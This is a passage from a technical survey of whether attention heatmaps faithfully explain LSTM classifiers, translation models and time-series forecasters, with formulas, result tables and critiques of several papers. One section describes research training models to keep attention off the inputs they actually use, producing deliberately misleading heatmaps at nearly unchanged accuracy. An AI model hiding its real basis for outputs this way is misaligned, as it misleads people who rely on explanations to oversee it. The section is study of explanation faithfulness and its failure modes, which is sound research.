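Suppose every hidden state in a document is the same vector $h$. The context vector is then

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h = h\sum_i \alpha_i = h$$

whatever the weights are, because they sum to one. A heatmap of those weights could show any pattern at all without affecting the prediction.

Real hidden states are not exactly equal, so the size of the differences matters. Let $\alpha$ and $\tilde\alpha$ be two sets of weights for the same document, and let $m$ be the mean of its hidden states. Both sets sum to one, so subtracting $m$ from every state leaves the difference between the two context vectors as it was:

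$$c - \tilde c = \sum_i (\alpha_i - \tilde\alpha_i)(h_i - m)$$

The weights therefore matter only to the extent that the hidden states differ from their mean. The table shows this for a model with two steps. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and shuffling swaps them. The model doubles the first element of the context vector, adds the second, and applies the logistic function to get the probability of a positive label.

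| Hidden states | Context vector | After the swap | Probability | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2) and (1.0, −0.2) | (1.0, 0.16) | (1.0, −0.16) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| (1.0, 0.2) and (−1.0, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.8, 0.2) | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Mohankumar and colleagues use a measure of similarity called conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, m)$$

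The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The first pair of states in the table has a conicity of 0.98 and the second pair 0.20.

Conicity also depends on the length of the text. For $n$ states of equal size at right angles to one another, conicity is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.24 for a 17-word sentence and 0.02 for a 2,000-word hospital note. A measured value therefore needs a baseline, and Mohankumar and colleagues provide one by computing the conicity of vectors with random directions.

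| Dataset | LSTM hidden states | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| IMDb | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Quora (whether two questions mean the same) | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Anaemia | 0.46 | 0.02 |
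| CNN news, question answering | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Neighbouring LSTM states are likely to be somewhat similar because the LSTM's memory is a running sum. They share most of their contents whenever the forget gates stay near 1.

The states are much more alike than they would be by chance, but they are far from identical. A conicity of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46° from the mean, while the states in the first row of the two-step example are only 11° from it. So the states' similar directions are probably only part of the reason shuffling changes the prediction so little. When attention covers many words, the states' differences from the mean can also partly cancel in the average.

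Conicity also leaves out the output layer. If the output in the first row were ten times the second element of the context vector, swapping the weights would change the output from 1.6 to −1.6 and reverse the label, even with a conicity of 0.98. The Diabetes notes may be a real example. They have a higher conicity than the Amazon reviews, but Jain and Wallace found that shuffling changed the predictions a lot for notes the model labelled as diabetic.

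### Two ways to make the hidden states differ

The first remedy, the Orthogonal LSTM, changes the network itself. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes the gates, the memory and a provisional hidden state $\hat h_t$ as an ordinary LSTM does.
2. It adds up the earlier hidden states, $\bar h_t = \sum_{i<t} h_i$. This sum points in the same direction as their mean.
3. It removes the part of the provisional state that lies in that direction:

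$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top \bar h_t}{\bar h_t^\top \bar h_t}\,\bar h_t$$

For example, if the earlier states add up to (2.0, 0) and the provisional state is (1.0, 0.2), the new hidden state is (0, 0.2). The network passes this vector to the attention layer and to the gates of the next step. It subtracts nothing from the memory, which still holds information from earlier words. The Orthogonal LSTM therefore makes hidden states different from one another but does not ensure that each one represents its own word.

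The second remedy, the Diversity LSTM, keeps the ordinary equations and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{conicity}(H)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mohankumar and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for most datasets. Training can then keep states somewhat similar where that helps the task.

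As intended, both methods lowered conicity, from 0.43–0.77 in the ordinary LSTMs to 0.07–0.33 in the Orthogonal LSTMs and 0.04–0.24 in the Diversity LSTMs. On the Quora questions, the Diversity LSTM reached 0.04, well below the 0.30 for random directions, so the penalty can spread states further apart than random directions are.

### What the retrained models gained and lost

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a network with attention but no recurrence.

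| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDb | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Anaemia | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 88.27 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| bAbI 2 (questions that need two facts) | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| CNN news, question answering | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

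The losses are mostly small, but on SST neither retrained LSTM beats the network without recurrence, and on IMDb the advantage is under half a point. For those tasks, someone who wants readable weights could drop the recurrence, since Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much better with gradients in such a network. On the CNN questions, where the network without recurrence does very badly, the remedies lower scores by 5 and 9 points. bAbI 2 is a surprising exception, with a gain of 16 points.

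Shuffling the weights substantially changed the output of both retrained models, whereas it had changed the ordinary LSTM's output little on several datasets. Mohankumar and colleagues also repeated Serrano and Smith's test of removing hidden states in order of attention, and the retrained models generally changed their label much sooner than the ordinary LSTM. In paraphrase detection the label was still slow to change, which they attribute to the model's need to check the whole sentence. In question answering even the ordinary LSTM had changed its answer quickly, because its attention tended to fall on the answer words in the passage.

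Their other comparisons concentrate on the Diversity LSTM.

| Measure | Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of attention with gradients | Amazon reviews | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Correlation of attention with gradients | Quora | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Correlation of attention with gradients | SNLI | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Share of attention on punctuation | Yelp reviews | 28.6% | 3.1% |
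| Share of attention on punctuation | Amazon reviews | 34.0% | 13.8% |
| Share of attention on punctuation | Quora | 23.0% | 3.4% |
| Share of cases where people preferred its heatmap | Yelp reviews | 27.7% | 72.3% |
| Share of cases where people preferred its heatmap | Quora | 11.6% | 88.4% |
| Share of cases where people preferred its heatmap | SNLI | 37.8% | 62.2% |

Attention's agreement with gradients rose on 13 of the 14 datasets. The exception was SNLI, even though its conicity had fallen from 0.56 to 0.12, so making the states differ doesn't guarantee that attention will match another measure of importance.

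These figures are Pearson correlations, which depend mainly on the words with large scores and so avoid much of the noise that affects Kendall's τ. On IMDb the correlation was already 0.80 for the ordinary LSTM, while Jain and Wallace found a τ of only 0.37 for negative reviews. The models differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement on film reviews involved words that hardly mattered.

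Another test used a separate network to pick out a small set of words from which the classifier could predict about as well as from the full text. In the ordinary SST model, these words made up 24% of the text and received 35% of the attention. In the Diversity LSTM, they made up 18% of the text and received 62% of the attention. This test gives better evidence of faithfulness than the results on punctuation or human preference because it depends on which words the classifier can use to predict.

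Punctuation made up only 10 to 12% of the words and symbols in the three datasets, but the ordinary models gave it two to three times that share of their attention. These weights may have been faithful even though they look absurd to a reader, because an LSTM's state at a full stop can contain a summary of the whole sentence, which a classifier could sensibly use. The heatmap would then correctly show that the classifier used that hidden state, but could mislead a reader into thinking the full stop itself mattered.

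Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps for 200 examples from each dataset. Their ratings show that people find the new heatmaps more plausible, but not that the heatmaps are more faithful.

### Tying each hidden state to its own word

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder start from the training objective. A classifier earns nothing for remembering individual words, only for the right label, so it can discard a word's identity and store evidence from elsewhere in its place. They tried four ways to keep each hidden state closer to its input:

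- **Concatenation** attaches the word's own vector to the hidden state.
- **A residual connection** adds the word's vector to the hidden state.
- **Tying** adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the average squared distance between each hidden state and its word's vector.
- **Masked-word training** hides 15% of the words at random and trains the encoder to predict them as well as the label.

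The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for models with the kind of attention layer Bahdanau and colleagues used, and how many points each score fell when the researchers shuffled the learned attention weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary: F1 | Loss | Tying: F1 | Loss | Masked words: F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
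| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

Both training penalties generally made the predictions depend more on the attention weights, and they lowered F1 by at most 2.7 points. With dot-product attention, however, masked-word training made the SST and IMDb models slightly less sensitive to shuffling than the ordinary models.

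To find out why, Tutek and Šnajder passed each hidden state through the output layer on its own, which gives the readout score from the earlier three-step example, converted into a probability. In the ordinary AG News model, a single hidden state gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.89. With tying, the average fell to 0.62. The ordinary encoder had encoded the predicted label in the states of neutral words, so changing which states received the most attention had little effect on the prediction.

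This explanation is more direct than conicity because it includes the output layer, and it fits most of the ordinary models. The average probability was 0.89 on AG News, 0.71 on SST, 0.63 on IMDb and 0.57 on Anaemia, and the loss from shuffling grew as the probability fell. The only exception is 20 Newsgroups, with a probability of 0.81 but a loss of 14 points.

Concatenation helped much less. On four of the five datasets in the table, shuffling reduced performance about as much as it did in the ordinary model, and the results for the residual connection were similar. Yet the residual connection preserved a lot of information about each word. Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between word vectors and hidden states, a measure of how well one predicts the other. On SST it was 2.3 for the ordinary model, 4.9 with tying and 5.1 with the residual connection. A hidden state can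 evidently represent its own word well and still contain the answer from the rest of the text. Attention to that state can explain something about the word only if the state contains little information about the answer from the rest of the text.

Their definition of faithfulness is closer to plausibility, because they call a word relevant if a human reader would judge it relevant to the task. The shuffling results don't depend on that definition, but they show only that the weights matter. An influential weight may still apply to a hidden state that mixes several words.

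Stacking LSTM layers seems to bring the problem back. In a preliminary experiment with three layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary model's score by only 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 on IMDb. Tying also helped less on IMDb, where shuffling lowered the tied model's score by 43 points with one layer but only 21 with three.

### Other training objectives

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiply each hidden state by a learned, context-independent score $s$ for its word, so the context vector becomes $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i h_i$. They tested explanations by deleting the top-ranked word from the text. When they ranked words in LSTMs by attention weight alone, the deletion changed the label in 6.2% of cases without the score and about 5% with it. When they ranked words by attention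 weight times its gradient, adding the score raised the rate from 8.3% to about 13%. This pattern makes sense because the weight is now one of three factors, so a heatmap of $\alpha$ alone omits more than before.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best ranking needed fewer deletions to change a label than occlusion or gradient × input in most comparisons. But they applied those two methods to models without the word scores. If a model's label changes easily, any ranking will need fewer deletions, and adding the word scores improved the rival methods too in most cases. The comparison therefore can't establish that attention explains a given model better than the other methods do.

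*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to train attention weights to look plausible to people: penalising attention that spreads widely, training on words that people had highlighted, and training on a rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives. All three could bring a bidirectional LSTM's attention closer to human highlights, but the number of LSTM layers had a larger effect. With more layers, the weights matched the highlights less well under every method. Too strong a penalty on spread was also harmful. In one SNLI example, it made the attention in the first sentence collapse onto the word "with".

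None of this measures faithfulness, which can conflict with plausibility. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) point out in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* that words about animals and the outdoors are unusually common in SNLI pairs where one sentence follows from the other. If a model exploits this pattern, a faithful heatmap should look strange to anyone who doesn't know about it. Training the attention weights on human highlights would make the heatmap look more plausible, but could hide the model's use of the pattern.

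*CVTA* (2026), a later paper, presents an attention model for irregular time series and tests it by setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero. On hospital data, this raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), which the paper treats as evidence that the weights are faithful. The narrow interval indicates that the rise is real, so the model is sensitive to these weights. But removing three other variables might have raised the error as much, so the test doesn't establish that the three most attended variables were the most important.

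### Whether the new model explains the old one

Madsen and colleagues' objection to trained adversaries applies to these remedies too. The Diversity LSTM is a different model from the ordinary LSTM and may compute the same label differently. Similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, and the large shift of attention away from punctuation is a reason to suspect it. A hospital that wants to know why its existing model flagged a patient can't find out from a replacement's heatmap, although it could switch to the replacement.

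That decision means retraining, choosing the strength of the penalty and accepting any loss of accuracy. It also means testing the new weights, since the gains varied with the dataset, the attention layer and the number of LSTM layers. Checking an existing model takes much less work. For example, the machine-life model in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* averages 30 bidirectional LSTM states, one per operating cycle. Successive cycles of a healthy machine are presumably similar, and their hidden states may be too. Shuffling the 30 weights would quickly show whether the forecast depends on them, and if it doesn't, the heatmap can't explain the forecast.

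Tutek and Šnajder's diagnosis also implies that the problem should be milder in translation. A classifier can copy one label into every hidden state, but a translation model has to produce many different words from the same states, so training should push its encoder to keep them distinct.

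## Testing attention in LSTM translation models

Translation models depend on attention more than most text classifiers do. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent models to translate image captions from English into German. The translations scored 24.4 BLEU with learned attention weights, 18.5 with equal weights and 14.9 with no attention. Misleading heatmaps from a film-review classifier could be attributed to the task hardly requiring attention, but translation models can produce them even though they need attention.

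### Replacing the weights for one output word at a time

Moradi and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM encoder-decoder to translate transcribed talks from German into English. For each output word, they replaced the attention weights and checked whether the model still produced the same word. They restored the original weights before moving to the next word, so changing the weights for one word never affected later words. In the "verfügbar" example, they removed all the weight from "verfügbar" and gave the most to "alle" ("everyone"), but the model still produced "accessible".

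The table shows how each replacement changes weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and how often the translation model still produced the same word. Function words, such as "the" and "of", have little meaning of their own. Moradi and colleagues also counted punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker as function words.

| Replacement | New weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
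| Shuffled, with a new top position | for example 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 33% | 6% |
| All equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 53% | 11% |
| Largest removed | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three above | | 68% | 21% |
| Only the largest kept | 1, 0, 0 | 71% | 83% |
| Largest kept, others equal | 0.7, then equal shares | 86% | 86% |
| Last encoder state only | 0, 0, 1 | 20% | 2% |
| No context vector | 0, 0, 0 | 9% | 0% |

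Shuffling the weights, making them equal and removing the largest all contradict the original heatmap, because the top position no longer has more weight than every other position. Under at least one of these changes, 68% of function words and 21% of content words stayed the same. Function words also made up 68% of the output, so about 53% of all output words stayed the same under at least one change.

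The 68% and 21% are lower bounds. Moradi and colleagues tried only three contradictory replacements because nobody can check every possible set of weights. A word that changed under all three might have stayed the same under a fourth, and an optimiser like the one Jain and Wallace used on classifiers would probably have found more such words.

These are lower bounds on how often contradictory weights exist, but not on how often the original heatmap is wrong. A replacement counts as contradictory whenever the position with the largest learned weight no longer ranks first, even if another position's learned weight was almost the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, since the translation model's own attention layer might never produce the replacement weights.

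### Function words and content words

The decoder chooses each word using its own state and the context vector. As a simplified example, suppose the chosen word's lead over the second-highest-scoring word is the sum of a contribution from the decoder's state and one from the context vector, and that the context vector's contribution can range from −2 to 3 depending on the attention weights. If the decoder's state contributes 4, no attention weights can change the chosen word. If it contributes 0.5, any weights that bring the context vector's contribution below −0.5 will change it. Function words often have the larger lead because the preceding words make them easy to predict.

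The results for individual words fit this account. At least one contradictory replacement left "'s" unchanged 95% of the time and "be" unchanged 91% of the time. Among content words, the rate was 88% for "bit" and 87% for "course", which an English speaker can often guess from the preceding words "a little" and "of". The rate for "just" was only 29%.

*Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021), a follow-up with the same kind of model, broke down the results by part of speech. In the translations from German, 84% of numbers changed under every contradictory replacement, compared with 63% of nouns, 47% of verbs and 19% of punctuation marks. A number is hard to predict from the rest of a translation, so the model has to get it from the source sentence.

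The end-of-sentence marker is an extreme case, since 94% of the 6,748 markers in the 2019 experiment were still predicted after at least one contradictory replacement of the attention weights. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that certain hidden units track the length of a translation, which would let the decoder stop without using the source. They advise against using attention to find out why a translation ended too early. Without the markers, the overall figure for function words would still be high, at about 66%.

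The translator needs some information from the source sentence to produce function words. With an empty context vector, it kept only 9% of them, all of them commas. This may overstate the need, because the decoder never received an empty context vector in training. With equal attention weights, the translator kept 53% of function words, so a rough average of the source sentence is often enough.

The same experiments also support attention as an explanation of content-word predictions. Removing the largest attention weight changed 85% of content words, and keeping only the most attended hidden state preserved 83%. For most content words, that one state therefore supplied nearly everything the decoder needed from the source. In Serrano and Smith's document classifiers, by contrast, removing the most attended sentence changed the label in only 9 to 14% of documents.

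That comparison favors the translator, which chooses from 50,000 words, while a classifier may have only two labels. A small disturbance could switch "accessible" to "available" even if the model relied on much the same information. A changed word is therefore weaker evidence than a changed label that attention explains the prediction, and an unchanged word is stronger evidence that it doesn't. The 83% figure doesn't have this weakness, because those words stayed the same after a drastic change to the attention weights, even with so many alternatives.

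### Training a translator to depend on its weights

In the 2021 paper, Moradi and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and define it as the share of output words that change under all three contradictory replacements. They then trained translators to score higher on it. After ordinary training, they continued with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid \alpha) + \log p(\hat y \mid \tilde\alpha)$$

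Here $y$ is the correct word, $\hat y$ is the word the translator chooses with its own weights $\alpha$, and $\tilde\alpha$ is a contradictory set of weights. The extra term rewards the translator for becoming less confident in its choice when $\tilde\alpha$ replaces $\alpha$. In practice they combined the terms for all three replacements and capped them to keep them from overwhelming the training for correct translation.

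For German to English, the share of words that changed under all three replacements rose from 76% to 89% for content words and from 32% to 86% for function words. Translation quality rose slightly, from 24.85 to 25.21 BLEU. The results for Czech to English were similar.

I would read the faithfulness gains cautiously, because the training used the same replacements as the test. The translator might have learned to change its output whenever the context vector is abnormal, without relying more on the right source words. Training only on shuffled weights did raise the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%. But equal weights also produce an unusual context vector, so this transfer doesn't rule out that explanation.

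Moradi and colleagues also trained a translation model to concentrate its attention on fewer words. The average spread of the weights fell from 0.29 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means all the weight is on one word and 1 means the weights are equal. The faithfulness score stayed at 76% for content words and rose only from 32% to 33% for function words. Concentrated attention makes a heatmap easier to read, but it did not make the heatmap more faithful in this experiment.

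### Whether the highlighted words are enough

Replacing weights tests only attention. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, devised a test that can compare it with other methods. They ask whether the words that a method selects are enough for a second model to reproduce the translator's choice:

1. The method scores every source word and every earlier output word for its importance to the next output word.
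2. The researchers keep only the highest-scoring source word and the highest-scoring earlier output word. In some experiments they keep more.
3. They train a second model to predict the translator's choice from those words alone.
4. They measure how well it predicts the translator's choices on new sentences.

The measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln Q(\hat y_t \mid w_t)\right)$$

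where $\hat y_t$ is the translator's choice, $w_t$ is the set of selected words and $Q$ is the probability that the second model gives to that choice. A perplexity of 5 means that the second model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Lower is better.

Li and colleagues tested a Transformer and a one-layer LSTM encoder-decoder on German-to-English translation. They tried three designs for the second model and used the best result for each method.

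| How the method ranks words | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chosen word's probability when a word is removed | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Attention weight | 13.8 | not scored |
| Gradient × input | 119.5 | 154.9 |

Attention has no score for the LSTM because that model's attention weights cover only the source words, so they can't be used to select the most important earlier output. A comparison restricted to source words could have included the LSTM's attention. The figure of 13.8 is for a Transformer and isn't evidence of how attention would have done on the LSTM. Li and colleagues didn't test relevance propagation on either model, so their results don't establish whether it explains translations better than attention does.

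The methods ranked in the same order for translation from Chinese and French into English. The ranking also stayed the same for the German Transformer when Li and colleagues selected more words. All the methods did better with more words, but the gains beyond two words from each side were small for every method except gradient × input.

However, a second model can reproduce the translator's choice without explaining it. The translator might choose "bit" because it has just written "a little", while the second model could predict "bit" just as easily from the German "bisschen". A method that selected "bisschen" would then score well even if the translator had hardly used that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with a simple network guided by an LSTM's weights had the same weakness.

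The test also favors methods that select words consistently. On the German data, gradient × input produced 2.62 million different combinations of selected words and output word for the Transformer, compared with 1.62 million for removal. The second model can learn more from combinations that recur, so a method could score lower for giving different explanations for different sentences, even if the translator used different words each time.

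Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, seem to contradict this ranking. In their test, a simple linear model had to recover a recurrent classifier's label from a few words selected by each method. Attention did better than their gradient and erasure methods, and they report similar conclusions for translation. But their gradient method, the absolute value of gradient × input, also did far worse than attention in Li and colleagues' experiment. Their erasure method repeatedly blanks out the word with the largest attention weight. It therefore ranks words by attention, not by the effect of removing them, so its result doesn't count against the best method in the table above.

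A more recent comparison using Transformers reverses part of the order. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, fed explanations of one translation model into the attention layers of a smaller one and measured how much the smaller model's translations improved. Attention was among the three most helpful methods, and the gradient alone helped less. This test probably favours attention, since the smaller model receives every explanation through its own attention layers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found that explanations helped more when a Transformer could reproduce them more accurately, and attention maps were the easiest to reproduce.

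### Agreement with human word alignment

Researchers have also judged attention in translation by comparing it with word alignments made by people. They usually link each output word to the source word with the largest weight and calculate an alignment error rate:

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of links taken from attention, $S$ is the set of links that the annotators marked as sure, and $P$ contains $S$ plus the links they marked as possible. The rate is 0 when $A$ includes every link in $S$ and no links outside $P$.

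In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) measured how closely attention followed word alignment in two four-layer LSTM translators, using 508 German-English sentence pairs. The alignment error rate was 0.60 for an ordinary attention model and 0.37 for a model with input feeding, which passes information about earlier attention to the next step. A dedicated alignment program had a rate of 0.31. The model with input feeding also translated better, scoring 27.18 BLEU compared with 23.85, which might suggest that attention should follow the alignment as closely as possible.

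The results for individual parts of speech contradict that conclusion. In the model with input feeding, attention followed the human alignment closely for nouns, while the mismatch for verbs was almost twice as large. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) suggests this is because a verb's subject and object can help determine what the verb means. Attention to a subject would count as an alignment error even if the model had used the subject in this way.

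Agreement with an alignment can also be misleading. The attention on "verfügbar" matched the correct alignment, but the translation model didn't need it to choose "accessible". Alignment error therefore measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Moradi and colleagues reject it as a test of faithfulness partly because a model's mistakes need faithful explanations as much as its correct outputs do, while a human alignment describes how the sentence should have been translated.

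Alignment error also leaves out output words that have no counterpart in the source, which made up 4.7% to 9.2% of the words in the three test sets Li and colleagues used. One example is "as a result of" in an English sentence about flight delays, where the Chinese original puts two clauses side by side. An explanation of why the translator added those words would be particularly useful, but alignment error can't be used to evaluate one.

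The two measures can also rank methods differently. On one Chinese-to-English task, the Transformer's attention had a lower alignment error (42.1%) than the size of the gradient (49.3%). But the words selected by attention were less useful for predicting the translator's choices than those selected by gradient size (perplexity of 27.3 versus 16.5).

### Keeping attention off the words a model needs

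Pruthi and colleagues didn't need human alignments because they used three artificial tasks in which the right explanation is obvious. The models had to copy a random sequence of symbols, reverse it or swap each pair of neighbours. Every output symbol depends on exactly one input symbol, and because the sequences are random, a model can't predict that symbol from the others.

The researchers then trained models to do the tasks while keeping attention away from the input they needed. They added a penalty to the training loss:

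$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \ln\left(1 - \sum_{i \in I}\alpha_i\right)$$

where $I$ is the set of needed inputs. With $\lambda = 1$, putting 0.9 of the attention on those inputs costs 2.3, while putting 0.1 there costs only 0.1. For translation, they used an automatic alignment program to decide which source words counted as needed. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the artificial tasks and BLEU for translation, with the percentage of attention on the needed inputs in brackets.

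| Task | Ordinary training | Mild penalty, λ = 0.1 | Strong penalty, λ = 1 | Equal weights | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping pairs | 100.0 (94.5) | 99.9 (24.4) | 99.8 (0.03) | 97.8 (5.2) | 96.4 (0) |
| Copying | 99.9 (98.8) | 100.0 (27.3) | 92.9 (0.02) | 93.8 (5.2) | 84.1 (0) |
| Reversing | 100.0 (94.1) | 100.0 (27.6) | 99.8 (0.01) | 88.1 (4.7) | 84.1 (0) |
| Translation | 24.4 (20.6) | 23.7 (7.0) | 20.6 (1.1) | 18.5 (5.9) | 14.9 (0) |

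With the strong penalty, the reversing model gave almost no attention to the one symbol that determined each output, yet it was still right 99.8% of the time. Its heatmap would highlight the wrong inputs for almost every output. In translation, the mild penalty reduced attention on the aligned words nearly to the level of equal weights, but lowered BLEU by only 0.7. The strong penalty reduced translation quality more, but the translations were still better than with equal weights.

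Recurrence lets the encoder pass a symbol from one hidden state to another. In some heatmaps, attention was consistently one or two positions away from the correct symbol because the encoder had passed the symbol to a neighbouring hidden state. In others, all the attention was on the first hidden state. Models that differed only in their random starting values avoided the penalty in different ways.

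The encoder-decoder models used gated recurrent units, not LSTMs, but Pruthi and colleagues showed in a related experiment that an LSTM can pass information along in the same way. They trained a bidirectional LSTM to identify the gender of the person in a biography, with a penalty for attending to the pronouns. After training, they set the pronouns' attention weights to zero, and the model was still right more than 99% of the time. A model without recurrence, trained with the same penalty, fell to about 50%.

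Training rewarded all these models for hiding which inputs they used, which ordinary translation training doesn't do. With ordinary training on the artificial tasks, 94 to 99% of the attention was on the correct input, so the heatmaps were good explanations. The same kind of network can therefore reach almost the same task accuracy with either a correct heatmap or a thoroughly misleading one. Someone who has only the heatmap and the task accuracy can't tell which it is without knowing how the model was trained or testing it directly.

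The best recent evidence on how much this mixing matters without a penalty comes from speech models. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared attention in Transformer-based speech recognition and translation models with the effect of blanking out parts of the input. They repeated the comparison with the encoder's output vectors to find out how much of any mismatch comes from mixing inside the encoder. In their English speech recogniser, attention correlated at 0.75 with the importance of the encoder's outputs but only at 0.58 with the importance of the input audio.

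Across all of Papi and colleagues' models, the correlation between attention and the importance of the input was between about 0.49 and 0.63. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is only about 24 to 40%. Papi and colleagues incorrectly treat the correlation itself as a percentage when they say that attention captures 49 to 63% of the relevance.

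They also blanked out the stretches of sound that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. On a scale where higher is better, attention got 41.2, and the importance scores from blanking got 52.9 at the same time resolution. Computing the importance scores took about 27 hours for the smallest model, while transcribing the same recordings and saving the attention weights took two and a half minutes.

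## Attention over time steps in forecasting models

Forecasting models are easier to test than translation models because their output is a number, so even a slight change is visible. A translation changes only when the model switches to another word. However, misleading heatmaps are harder to spot in forecasting. Most series follow a daily or weekly cycle, and neighbouring readings are usually similar, so weight on the last few hours or on the same hour yesterday looks sensible.

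*Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023), a survey, calls the link between attention weight and importance the key assumption of every attention-based method. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) relies on this assumption for a widely used forecaster that combines LSTM layers with Transformer-style attention. The forecaster's weights spiked at daily intervals on electricity and traffic data, and the paper takes such patterns to show which past time steps the model bases its decisions on. *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction* applies the same network to blood sugar. Where the earliest readings stand out in its attention plot, the paper describes them as around six times more relevant to the prediction than most of the others. A ratio of weights can't support that conclusion,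 as in the earlier three-step example.

Hertel (2025) calls the use of attention weights to explain forecasts common but controversial. In *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting*, Arabzadeh and Frank reviewed 50 studies from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that systematic evaluation of the explanations remains limited.

### Recent hours in a heating forecast

In *Explainable multi-step heating load forecasting*, Neubauer, Brandt and Kriegel (2025) used an encoder-decoder model to forecast hourly heating demand over the next 24 hours for an apartment building and a district heating system. They mapped the temporal attention and concluded that it shows the importance of the most recent time steps. They also used Deep SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input moved a prediction away from a reference value, to show how individual past hours and variables influenced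 the forecasts.

This conclusion fits their finding that forecasts were more accurate when the model received 24 past hours instead of 48. The older hours evidently added little that the model could use. But this finding compares two separately trained models, and it doesn't show which of the 24 hours a particular forecast depended on.

Recent hours probably matter for heating, because buildings warm up and cool down slowly. But a recurrent encoder would often produce the same heatmap for another reason. Its last hidden state is the only one computed after the whole window, so it is a natural place to summarize all 24 hours. A large weight there could come from a model that uses only the latest reading or from one that uses the entire day. *MGP-AttTCN*, which presents a model for predicting sepsis, makes a similar objection to attention over LSTM encodings. Deep SHAP assigns influence to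 the readings themselves, so comparing it with attention on the same forecasts could help distinguish the two cases.

### A blast furnace and an artificial lag

In *Attention Mechanism for Multivariate Time Series Recurrent Model Interpretability*, Schockaert, Leperlier and Moawad (2020) forecast the temperature of the molten iron from a blast furnace three hours ahead. They wanted process engineers to accept the predictions, and the engineers needed to know which measurements mattered and when, because a change in the furnace can take hours to affect the metal.

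Their model has a single LSTM layer and no decoder. It works as follows:

1. The LSTM produces a hidden state for every minute in a window of 500 minutes.
2. An attention layer weights all the hidden states except the current one and combines them into a context vector.
3. The output layer receives the context vector together with the current hidden state and produces the forecast.
4. To divide the attention among the input series, a gradient method called guided backpropagation traces each weighted hidden state back to the inputs from the same minute.

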